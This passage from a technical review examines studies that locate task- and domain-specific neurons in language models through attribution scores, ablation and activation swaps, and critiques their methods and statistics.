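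Zeroing the neurons tests the chosen sets directly, so none of this invalidates the experiments. But that test is the only evidence for the sets, and the derivation does not guarantee that the size of a score matches the neuron's effect.

### Legal reasoning

Onami and colleagues applied their signed score, which uses the probability of the right answer, to seven newer models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters. They selected the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks, counting the outputs of the query, key and value steps in attention as neurons along with feed-forward neurons. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law, medical questions, physical common sense, mathematics problems and translation.

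Setting the selected neurons to zero brought accuracy close to zero in most cases. Onami and colleagues report that suppressing an equal number of random neurons left performance almost unchanged, but their results support this for only some tasks.

| Model and task | Baseline accuracy (%) | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese law | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
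| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.1 | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Swiss law | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swiss law | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

For Qwen3-8B on Swiss law, removing random neurons tripled the accuracy. In the last row, even removing the selected neurons improved accuracy. This is probably because accuracy partly depends on whether the model gives its answer in a form the scoring program accepts. The questions on physical common sense have two options, so guessing should give about 50 percent. Yet the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B gets 11.2 percent, and Qwen3-8B falls from 78.8 percent to zero when its selected neurons are off. A model that had lost its knowledge of physics but could still choose an option would do much better.

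The selection rule makes this kind of failure likely because it favors any neuron that increases the probability of the right answer, including neurons that increase the probability of every answer option. In Ruscio and colleagues' terms for task loss, such neurons reduce leakage but not confusion. Removing them could stop the model from answering in the expected form without affecting its legal knowledge.

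The tests across tasks partly address this problem, since a general failure to answer should appear on every multiple-choice task. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing one task's neurons left performance on the others mostly intact. In the two Qwen models, it brought performance on nearly all tasks close to zero. Onami and colleagues then removed the neurons common to all seven tasks from each set. These made up 316 of the 5,529 selected neurons in Qwen3-8B and 2,055 of the 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B. After this step, suppressing a task's remaining neurons mainly hurt that task in every model.

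This specificity depends on the cutoff. Performance on all tasks collapsed with the top 1 percent of neurons, while only some combinations of model and task showed a selective effect with the top 0.3 percent. Onami and colleagues chose 0.5 percent because task-specific neurons appeared most clearly there, so the result is less secure than if they had fixed the cutoff in advance.

The evidence for a legal domain is weaker still. The neuron sets for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly in five models, and in three models suppressing the neurons for one legal task tended to harm the other two. But in four models the legal sets also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense. All five tasks are multiple-choice, unlike mathematics and translation, so the grouping could reflect the answer format. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, because its legal neurons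 overlapped with those for mathematics and hardly at all with those for physical common sense.

### Helpful and harmful neurons

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) reduce the format problem by instead differentiating the probability of the right option among the four offered, ignoring all other tokens. Their method, NeuronLLM, therefore gives no credit to a neuron that raises all four options equally. The negative logarithm of this probability corresponds to confusion, without the leakage term.

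NeuronLLM estimates each neuron's effect with integrated gradients, using 16 points between zero and the actual activation. It uses only five questions per task, each presented in three versions with the options in a different order. For each question, it keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons. It discards any neuron that scores as helpful for one question and harmful for another, adds up the remaining neurons' scores, and selects the 100 most helpful and 100 most harmful neurons for the task.

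Li and colleagues tested the sets on recognizing names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. To impair the model, they set the activations of helpful neurons to zero and doubled those of harmful ones. To improve it, they did the opposite. They changed 100 neurons in total, about 0.03 percent of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller models. The percentages below are relative to each model's original accuracy and averaged over the four tasks. Common neurons are those that NeuronLLM selected for more than one task.

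| Model | Fall, task's own neurons | Fall, common neurons | Rise, task's own neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.4% | 38.5% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2, 7 billion parameters | 54.2% | 53.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 33.0% | 14.5% | 9.2% |

Changing random neurons had almost no effect. The improvements in performance are important evidence, because an intervention that merely breaks something would not produce them. The impaired models still scored above zero. For example, the smaller Llama 2 fell from 60 to about 28 percent on names and from 56 to about 28 percent on commonsense questions, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

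However, much of the damage was not specific to one task. In Baichuan 2, 100 common neurons caused almost the same fall as the neurons chosen for each task. These common neurons may help the model convert any answer into an option letter, and a model that can't do this will also score about 25 percent when the options are shuffled. After Li and colleagues excluded them, the remaining neurons mainly affected the task they were chosen for.

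They interpret the opposing groups as functional antagonism, comparable to pathways in the brain that promote and suppress movement. Their evidence is that changing both groups works better than changing either alone. But for each task they tried mixtures from all harmful to all helpful and reported the best one. The combined condition therefore includes both single-group conditions, so it would usually score higher even if the groups did not interact. There is better evidence that harmful neurons exist, since changing them alone lowered the smaller Llama 2's accuracy by 44.6 percent in one direction and raised it by 10.8 percent in the other.

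Li and colleagues excluded tasks that the models could not do at all, arguing that there would be no specific mechanism to find. They did not test this. The procedure would return a neuron set even for a task the model fails, because a ranking always has a top 100.

### Domains that activations reveal but removal does not separate

A model can carry information about a domain without having neurons reserved for it. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for domain-specific neurons among the 939,008 feed-forward neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four academic areas (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, English, computer code, Spanish and Chinese.

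They measured each neuron's average activation size in each of the four domains, without using gradients, and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron equally active in all four domains has a share of 25 percent for each. After excluding the 0.1 percent of neurons that were most active overall, they selected the 2 percent with the highest share for a domain and set them to zero. From the resulting effect, they subtracted the effect of zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

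The separation was clear for languages and code. Between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons had a share above 60 percent for one domain. Zeroing a domain's set raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, and changed the loss on the other domains by no more than 0.06. Zeroing the Chinese set in Mistral-7B raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by 0.013.

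No neuron had a share above 60 percent for any academic subject. Zeroing a subject's neuron set reduced accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, and on the others by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this flat, although the averages still show some selectivity. They add that for three of the four subjects, accuracy fell by similar amounts inside and outside the subject, while zeroing the elementary science set harmed all subjects. Yet a linear classifier identified a question's subject from the activations with more than 85 percent accuracy.

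Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons form when domains use different tokens. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on each language changes different weights. Biology and physics questions are both in English and share much of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train models on data with varying token overlap. The two comparisons also use different measures, loss for languages and multiple-choice accuracy for subjects.

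If the explanation is right, the lack of a separate neuron set is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Physical reasoning and theory of mind, when tested in ordinary English, are more like the academic subjects than the languages, so even a model that had mastered both would probably have no dedicated neurons for them.

The null result also applies only to the size of activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on both biology and physics questions, but its gradient is −0.2 on biology and zero on physics. Its gradient-times-activation scores are therefore −0.2 and zero. A gradient-based ranking would assign it to biology, but the activation-based measure would miss it because its activations are equal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods may find other neurons.

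Their sets for different subjects had almost no neurons in common, with a maximum overlap of 1.6 percent, but removing them did not separate the subjects cleanly. This is partly because a neuron's four shares add up to 100 percent, so a neuron with a high share for one domain can't have a high share for another. Small overlap can therefore result from the selection rule rather than from neurons specializing by subject.

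The label given to a set of neurons also depends on which domains are compared. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did. If mathematics had been included as a fifth domain, some of these neurons might have had a different label.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

Functions can also be separate even when they use the same neurons. Suppose task A depends on a₁ + a₂ and task B on a₁ − a₂, and that the activations are 3 and 1. The sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting neuron 1 to zero disturbs both tasks, because the sum becomes 1 and the difference becomes −1. Subtracting 2 from both activations instead makes them 1 and −1, so the sum that A depends on becomes zero while the difference that B depends on is still 2.

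Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. They trained a transformation that divides a network's activations into a part for one function, a part for another and a remainder. The most restricted version can only sort single units into groups. A second version can rotate the coordinates, so that each new coordinate mixes several units. A third can use any reversible linear map, with a limit on how much it stretches the space.

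Saha and colleagues tested the divisions by removing parts of recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a state from one step to the next. The networks had 256 units, used either softplus or tanh as their non-linear function, and had learned 11 simple tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For a pair of tasks, they removed each task's part in turn and measured accuracy on both tasks. Each removal was intended to lower accuracy on that part's task but not on the other. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative.

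| How the activations were divided | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Into sets of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching only single units in the tanh networks would have missed the separate machinery for the two tasks. Flexible transformations do not automatically create separation. For pairs of tasks that need much of the same computation, the index never exceeded 0.052. In other networks, trained to classify a stimulus by either motion or color, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. This fell to 0.01 when Saha and colleagues shuffled the target answers before training the map, and to 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

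The motion and color networks also show that a network may not use information that can be decoded from its activations. A single direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, with an R² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace found by the linear map lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percent and on color by less than 4 percent. A classifier that recognizes a question's subject, like the one Armstrong and colleagues trained, may similarly rely on information the model doesn't use to answer.

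The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning in models including Pythia-410M, and tested the result by retrieval instead of removal. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbor in the syntax part had the same structure, and whether its nearest neighbor in the meaning part was a paraphrase. The syntax part was better than the meaning part at finding the same structure, with a relative advantage of 0.33 for single units, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.94 after a general linear map. These figures are for Pythia-410M according to the table's caption, but for GPT-2 XL according to the text.

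The abstract describes this as a dissociation under ablation, but the retrieval test can't establish that, because it shows only that the two kinds of information are separable, not that the model uses them separately. The test also used a whole layer's representation, averaged over the tokens, rather than feed-forward neurons. Those neurons may be more likely to specialize because a non-linear function is applied to each one separately.

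A network may represent a function as a direction that combines several neurons, which weakens conclusions drawn from neuron sets. In the example with a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, both neurons have nonzero scores on both tasks, so the tasks' sets overlap completely although their functions are separable. The lack of dedicated neurons for academic subjects also does not show that the subjects are inseparable, since Armstrong and colleagues did not look for directions that combine neurons.

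This problem doesn't affect a layer's total score. If task A's margin is a₁ + a₂, the gradients of the margin are both 1, and the scores of 3 and 1 add up to 4. With the sum and the difference as coordinates instead, the scores are 4 and zero, which also add up to 4. The total stays the same under any reversible linear change of coordinates within a layer, because the change in the gradients exactly offsets the change in the activations. Mixed directions therefore can't explain why a domain's total is close to zero, although they can explain why no neuron set stands out for that domain.

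## Forty-six tasks in six large models

Armstrong and colleagues found no clearly separate neurons for academic subjects, and their explanation suggests there are none for physical and social reasoning either. In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported the opposite in six much larger models, where tasks from the same domain shared several times as many high-scoring neurons as tasks from different domains. They ranked neurons by swap scores instead of activation size.

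### Four domains from brain research

Neuroscientists locate a specialized brain network by comparing activity during two tasks, such as reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a core language network in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. This network responds selectively to language, whether heard or read. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with brain damage confined to these areas. These people had severe trouble with language but could still largely calculate, reason and work out what other people believe.

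Han and colleagues took their four domains from this kind of research. Eight language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word categories. Twenty formal-reasoning tasks (nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and simple algorithms) correspond to the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as a task gets harder. Nine social tasks, on emotions, goals, beliefs, relationships and norms, correspond to the theory-of-mind network. Nine physical tasks, on properties such as buoyancy and stability, correspond to a network for intuitive physics.

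The match between tasks and brain networks is partly a hypothesis. Han and colleagues say that nobody has tested many of these tasks with brain scans, so they assigned those according to what each network generally does. The account of the brain is also disputed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think it relies too heavily on one kind of brain imaging, or who reject the separation of language from its uses. Fedorenko is an author of both the review and the study of the six models. Even if the account of the brain is wrong, one can still ask whether a model's neurons group the tasks in the same way.

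### From prompt pairs to neuron sets

Each task consists of minimal pairs. In one language task, the correct completion of the original prompt, "Some customers know these", is "men", and that of the alternative, "Some customers know this", is "man". In one physical task, the original prompt gives two worked examples, in which wet peat moss absorbs light and a window pane reflects it, and then describes someone pointing a flashlight at rough charcoal. The alternative prompt replaces the whole charcoal scene with one in which light falls on the steel blade of a kitchen knife, so the answer changes from "absorbs" to "reflects".

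The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All had further training to follow instructions. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60 percent of the pairs, and they discarded the pairs it got wrong. A model guessing between two answers would get both right 25 percent of the time. Average accuracy was between 81 and 85 percent in every domain.

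For each remaining pair, they computed every feed-forward neuron's swap score (activation difference times gradient) at the last token before the answer, then added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs. A positive total marks a helpful neuron. They kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest positive totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They compared tasks by the Jaccard index, the same ratio of shared to combined neurons that Leng and Xiong used. In Qwen2.5-32B, each set has about 1,770 neurons. If two sets share 390 neurons, they contain 3,150 distinct neurons in total, and their overlap is 12.4 percent. Two random sets of this size would typically share two neurons, an overlap of about 0.05 percent.

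A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, so the wording of a pair determines which neurons a task can reveal. One physical task asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the alternative prompt asks which is harder. A neuron that encodes how well bricks stack would have the same activation on both, so it would never enter the set. Neurons that respond to "easier" and "harder", or that combine those words with facts about the objects, are more likely to score highly. Two of the nine physical tasks have this structure, and three of the four logic tasks switch between asking which statement is right and which is wrong.

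### Overlap and swaps

Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Averages for individual models ranged from 11.1 to 14.2 percent within domains and from 2.3 to 3.5 percent across them. When Han and colleagues randomly reassigned the tasks' domain labels, they almost never found a gap this large (p < 0.0001). The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across models, with an average Kendall's correlation of 0.70.

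The top neurons of different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. Domains share many of these neurons, though far fewer than tasks within a domain do. Functions could still be more separate than this overlap suggests if they depend on different combinations of the same neurons.

Because the scores only estimate a neuron's effect, Han and colleagues also intervened on the selected neurons. They took the top neurons for a source task, ran the model on the original prompts of a different target task, and replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the target task's alternative prompt. For example, they could take the neurons for choosing between "man" and "men" and test them on "The actresses", which calls for "stand". These neurons would receive their activations from "The actress", while the rest of the network still processed the plural. If the model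 then preferred "stands", the neurons for the source task would also carry information relevant to the target task.

They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the averages for each domain, with overlaps in percent and drops in percentage points.

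| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Drop within | Drop on other domains' tasks, using this domain's neurons | Drop on this domain's tasks, using other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

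The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning. Its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, and many of these tasks are close variants, such as addition with two numbers and addition with three. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be 11.4 percent and the average drop 19.1 points. Both would still be far above the figures across domains.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Overlap was significantly higher within the domain than across domains (p = 0.017), but neither swapping social neurons during other tasks (p = 0.074) nor swapping other domains' neurons during social tasks (p = 0.146) showed a significant difference. The differences were in the expected direction, and with only nine tasks the test may have missed a real effect.

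The social tasks also provide little evidence about theory of mind in the strict sense. Only one concerns what a person believes, and there the belief follows directly from what the person sees. None requires the model to separate the truth from someone's false belief. In another task, the model has to predict that a person praised in class feels proud, which it might do by associating praise with pride.

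Swapping the language neurons had little effect on other domains, but this may not mean that those domains don't need them. A swap changes a neuron only as much as its activation differs between the target task's two prompts. The charcoal and knife prompts don't differ consistently in grammar, so a neuron that tracks singular and plural might have almost the same activation on both. Swapping it would then do nothing, even if the model needed it to read the question. Setting the language neurons to zero is a better test, and in Qwen2.5-32B this lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.7 points. However, the language sets leave out any neuron that plays the same role in reading every sentence.

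Han and colleagues also found that the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle and late layers, and that only language has a substantial number in the early ones. They take this as a sign that the model processes language first and then passes the result to the reasoning systems. Some of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this" differ only in the last word. If no instruction follows that word, even the first layer receives different input at the position where the researchers measured the neurons. The charcoal and knife prompts both end with the same request for an answer, so early neurons at that position can differ only after attention has brought in information about the scene.

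### Wider sets and weaker interventions

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets ranging in size from 0.05 to 5 percent of the neurons. The overlaps in the table are averages over the six models. The drops are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, averaged with equal weight for each domain.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Drop within domains | Drop on other domains' tasks |
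|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between overlaps remains significant at every cut-off, but the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues attribute part of the decline to larger sets from the same network overlapping more by chance, but chance explains little of it. Two random sets of 5 percent would overlap by 2.6 percent, and subtracting this from both averages raises the ratio only to about 1.5.

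The drops in accuracy suggest that much of what a task depends on lies outside its most specialized neurons. Widening the sets from the top 0.1 percent of neurons to the top 5 percent increases the drop within domains by 24.7 points and the drop on other domains by 14.6 points. The added neurons therefore have more than half as much effect outside their domain as inside it. The top 0.1 percent have only about a ninth as much effect outside as inside, so the domains have largely distinct neurons only at the very top of the ranking.

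The size of the effect also depends heavily on the intervention. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared swapping, setting neurons to zero, and mean ablation, which sets each neuron to its average activation over a collection of text. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the source and target tasks come from the same domain.

| Domain | Swapped values | Average values | Zero |
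|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting the neurons to average values or zeros lowered scores in other domains by 0.3 to 1.3 points, so each domain's neurons still affected its own tasks more than others. But for physical reasoning, average values lowered scores within the domain by only 1.8 points, compared with 14.9 for swaps.

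A swap has a larger effect than mean ablation because it adds evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose a set of neurons adds 1 to the margin for the original answer on the original prompt and subtracts 1 on the alternative prompt, while the rest of the network adds 0.8 on the original. The margin is 1.8. Setting the neurons to their average removes their contribution and leaves a margin of 0.8, so the answer is still right. Swapping them changes the margin to −0.2, which makes the answer wrong. The neurons can therefore cause a wrong answer even though the model doesn't need them to get the right one.

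The physical-reasoning figures fit this example. The swaps are good evidence that the selected neurons carry information about several physical tasks, but much weaker evidence that the model relies on them for physical reasoning. When these neurons are set to their average values, the model answers nearly all the questions as well as before.

Han and colleagues also give a free-text example, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. When they set the language neurons to zero, the answer was physically correct but had grammar and spelling errors. When they set the physical neurons to zero, the answer was grammatical but got the physics wrong. This is only one question, and to make the effects visible they used the top 5 percent of neurons, the cut-off at which the domains are least separate.

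### Wording, format and answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings. The neuron sets might therefore group the tasks by topic rather than by the reasoning they require. To check this, Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the 46 tasks into four groups, using either neuron overlap or prompt similarity. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

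| Basis for grouping | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap recovers the domains much better than any measure of text similarity. In a second check, Han and colleagues predicted the overlap of each pair of tasks from how similar their prompts were and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap, whichever similarity measure they used (p < 0.001). But the coefficient for sharing a domain was only 0.14 when they used sentence embeddings, the measure that best recovers the domains from text, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for three other measures. Similarity of meaning may therefore explain a good part of the grouping, and a better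 measure of it might explain more.

Similar question formats are harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a third scene to label. These seven make up 21 of the domain's 36 pairs, and some of the neurons they share may help the model use the examples rather than reason about physics. Three social tasks also have two worked examples, so these neurons, if they matter, could help explain why physical reasoning overlaps more with other domains than language or formal reasoning does. Han and colleagues could test this by presenting the physical questions in several formats and checking whether the overlap persists.

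The text measures also cover only the prompts, not the answers. A neuron near the output that raises the logit for "37" whenever the model has computed that answer could score highly on every arithmetic task with answers in digits, whatever the calculation. Two tasks would then share neurons because they use the same answers.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this possibility for arithmetic. They looked for circuits, which are small subnetworks that reproduce a model's behavior on a task, in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found similar circuits for calculations in digits and in words, even though the prompts and answers used different tokens. They found a different circuit when a model had to spell out an expression like "2 * 1 + 3" than when it had to calculate the same expression. Similarity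 between circuits depended mostly on whether the tasks were linguistic or arithmetic, and much less on vocabulary.

This makes it less likely that words or answers alone explain the division between language and formal reasoning. But Kisako and colleagues used attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as units instead of neurons, and they did not test physical or social reasoning, where shared topics and templates are the greatest concern.

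### Earlier searches for a language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for specialized units using the same comparison neuroscientists use. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units whose activations were most clearly higher for the sentences. Their units were the numbers in the output of each transformer layer, not feed-forward neurons, and the selection did not use gradients. In all ten models where they removed the top 1 percent, performance on language tests fell sharply, while removing random units had little effect. One model normally completed the phrase about the quick brown fox correctly, but with the selected units removed it repeated "fool".

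They then adapted two other comparisons from neuroscience. To find reasoning units, they compared hard and easy arithmetic problems. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. They found specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the difference from Han and colleagues' results could come from either model size or the method of selecting units.

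Hanna and colleagues argue that the evidence for a language network in this study has another explanation. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. These units can easily show a large difference between sentences and made-up words, and even slight changes to them can ruin the model's output. A random selection would usually include fewer of them. Removing the selected units could therefore destroy the model's language ability even if those units aren't specialized for language. Han and colleagues' main swaps avoid this problem because they replace each neuron's activation with one it naturally has on a similar prompt.

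Hanna and colleagues compared formal linguistic tasks, such as agreement and word forms, with functional ones, which use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found each task's circuit with integrated gradients. A circuit had to recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with values from the alternative prompt.

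The median overlap between the connections in two circuits was 15 percent when both tasks were formal, and 11 percent when both were functional or there was one of each. This provides little support for a single language network. Han and colleagues found a much clearer difference, with an average overlap of 9.9 percent among language tasks and 1.0 percent between language and other domains. Their choice of tasks may be part of the reason. Five of their eight language tasks depend on singular and plural, and three of those test agreement between a word like "this" or "these" and its noun. They also selected neurons instead of connections and kept only those with positive scores, while Hanna and colleagues included connections that worked against the right answer.

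Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran one task with another task's circuit. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11 percent of the performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14 percent on other functional tasks. Between the two types, the medians were 1 and 5 percent. This test leaves the source task's circuit alone and disturbs everything else, almost the reverse of Han and colleagues' swap test, which disturbs only the source task's neurons. Both tests show that tasks of the same type share more components, but the low recovery rates mean that no task's circuit is close to sufficient for another task.

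Neither earlier study separates physical reasoning from social reasoning. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models of this size were generally poor at it, so there would have been little behavior to trace. The evidence for a division among kinds of reasoning therefore comes mainly from Han and colleagues.

### A small model that can do only the language tasks

To test whether the grouping depends on ability, Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using all 46 tasks, even those the model could not do. GPT-2 got both prompts of a pair right 77 percent of the time in language, but only 3 percent in formal reasoning, 5 percent in physical reasoning and 9 percent in social reasoning. The last three are far below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer on both prompts, so it got one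 right and the other wrong.

In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains (p = 0.0003). The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each of the large models. GPT-2's difference is just over half the smallest value among the large models, although Han and colleagues call it an order of magnitude weaker.

They then left out one domain at a time. Without language, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the difference to 0.17 standard deviations (p = 0.05). When they left out any other domain, the ratio stayed at 2.70 or higher. Almost all the grouping therefore came from language, the only domain in which GPT-2 was competent.

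This is evidence that grouping follows ability. GPT-2 received the same questions as the large models, in the same templates and with the same domain labels. If similar wording or the scoring method were enough to produce the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too. Han and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of physical and social words, so representing those meanings was evidently not enough to produce separate groups for physical and social reasoning.

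But GPT-2 differs from the other models in much more than its ability to reason. The others have about 190 to 1,000 times as many parameters, and GPT-2 was trained on different data and wasn't trained to follow instructions. Any of these differences could affect how its neurons group. The grouping could also depend on whether a model can use the worked-example format. If a model can't learn from two worked examples, there is no reason to expect it to use the same neurons for seven tasks that rely on them, regardless of how much physics it has learned.

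The network's size also makes the comparison less precise. GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so each task's set contains only 37. If two tasks share one neuron, their overlap is 1.4 percent, and a second shared neuron raises it to 2.8 percent. Small errors in the ranking can therefore change the overlap considerably.

Changing the prompt also hardly affects GPT-2's choice between answers on the tasks it fails. There may be little effect to attribute to individual neurons, but the procedure still selects the 37 with the highest scores. These neurons could differ from task to task simply because small scores are unreliable. The lack of grouping would then result from failing the tasks, as Han and colleagues argue, but we couldn't use it to tell whether GPT-2 had begun to form the relevant neurons.

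One could test the role of ability without changing the model by comparing tasks that a large model passes with those it fails. OLMo-2-32B met the 60 percent threshold on only 35 of the 46 tasks, and Han and colleagues excluded the other 11 from its analysis. If the neurons for those 11 tasks overlapped much less with the neurons for other tasks in their domains, neither size nor training could explain the difference. One could also follow one model through training and check whether the neurons for a domain begin to overlap when its accuracy rises.

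## Pythia-410M followed step by step

In a September 2026 preprint, Li and Li trained Pythia-410M from random weights, scored its feed-forward neurons at every step, and looked for the moment when tasks from the same domain begin to share neurons. They concluded that sharing grows only in domains the model is learning. They identified those domains with the first-order loss decomposition, so the conclusion depends on whether the decomposition can detect learning.

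### Two runs and fourteen tasks

The model trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, academic writing and computer code. Each training step used about 2.1 million (2²¹) tokens, and the learning rate rose linearly from 0.000002 to 0.00009. The longest recordings end at step 165, after about 346 million tokens. The public Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, so the results cover roughly the first 0.1 percent of a normal training run.

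Li and Li trained the model twice, storing numbers in 16 bits in run 1 and 32 bits in run 2. They say the two runs used the same architecture and data, but note in an appendix that they have not confirmed whether the random seed, learning-rate schedule and batches were also the same. Differences between the runs are therefore hard to explain. Most of the detailed results come from run 2.

The tasks come from Han and colleagues' collection. Eight are about language, two about theory of mind, and four about physical reasoning (temperature, solubility, elasticity and buoyancy). Li and Li mention four domains but list no formal-reasoning tasks.

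They computed two kinds of score for each task. To find the task's neurons, they used the same swap score as Han and colleagues and kept the 983 neurons with the highest positive values, which is 1 percent of the network's neurons. The overlap of two tasks is the number of neurons they share, divided by 983. To check whether the model was learning a task, they added up the task's removal scores.

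Two random sets of 983 neurons would overlap by about 1 percent. Li and Li use a higher baseline of 4.2 percent, taken from three of the language tasks. All three test whether a noun agrees in number with a word like "this" or "these". One uses regular nouns ("those boys"), one uses irregular nouns ("those axes"), and one puts an adjective before the noun ("these bad dishes"). The regular and irregular tasks are the study's main pair. The baseline is the average of the adjective task's overlap with each of them after one training step.

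### The totals for each domain

The language total became steadily more negative, while the other two domains hardly moved.

| Tasks | Total score |
|---|---|
| Language, whole domain | from −0.29 to −1.77 |
| Irregular nouns | lowest language task, at −1.23 |
| Nouns after an adjective | near zero, with a minimum of −0.34 at step 144 |
| Physical reasoning, whole domain | within 0.05 of zero |
| Theory of mind, whole domain | within 0.05 of zero |

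There is a reasonable case for Li and Li's reading. A total near zero can also mean that a network has mastered a task, but a small model is unlikely to have mastered buoyancy after 165 steps. Even the fully trained GPT-2 failed almost all the physical tasks. And when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, its total tends to fall as it starts to learn.

However, the language total was already −0.29 when the model had barely trained, about six times as far from zero as the physics total ever got. So only the change in a total could be the sign of learning, not its distance from zero. Li and Li don't make clear how they calculated the totals.

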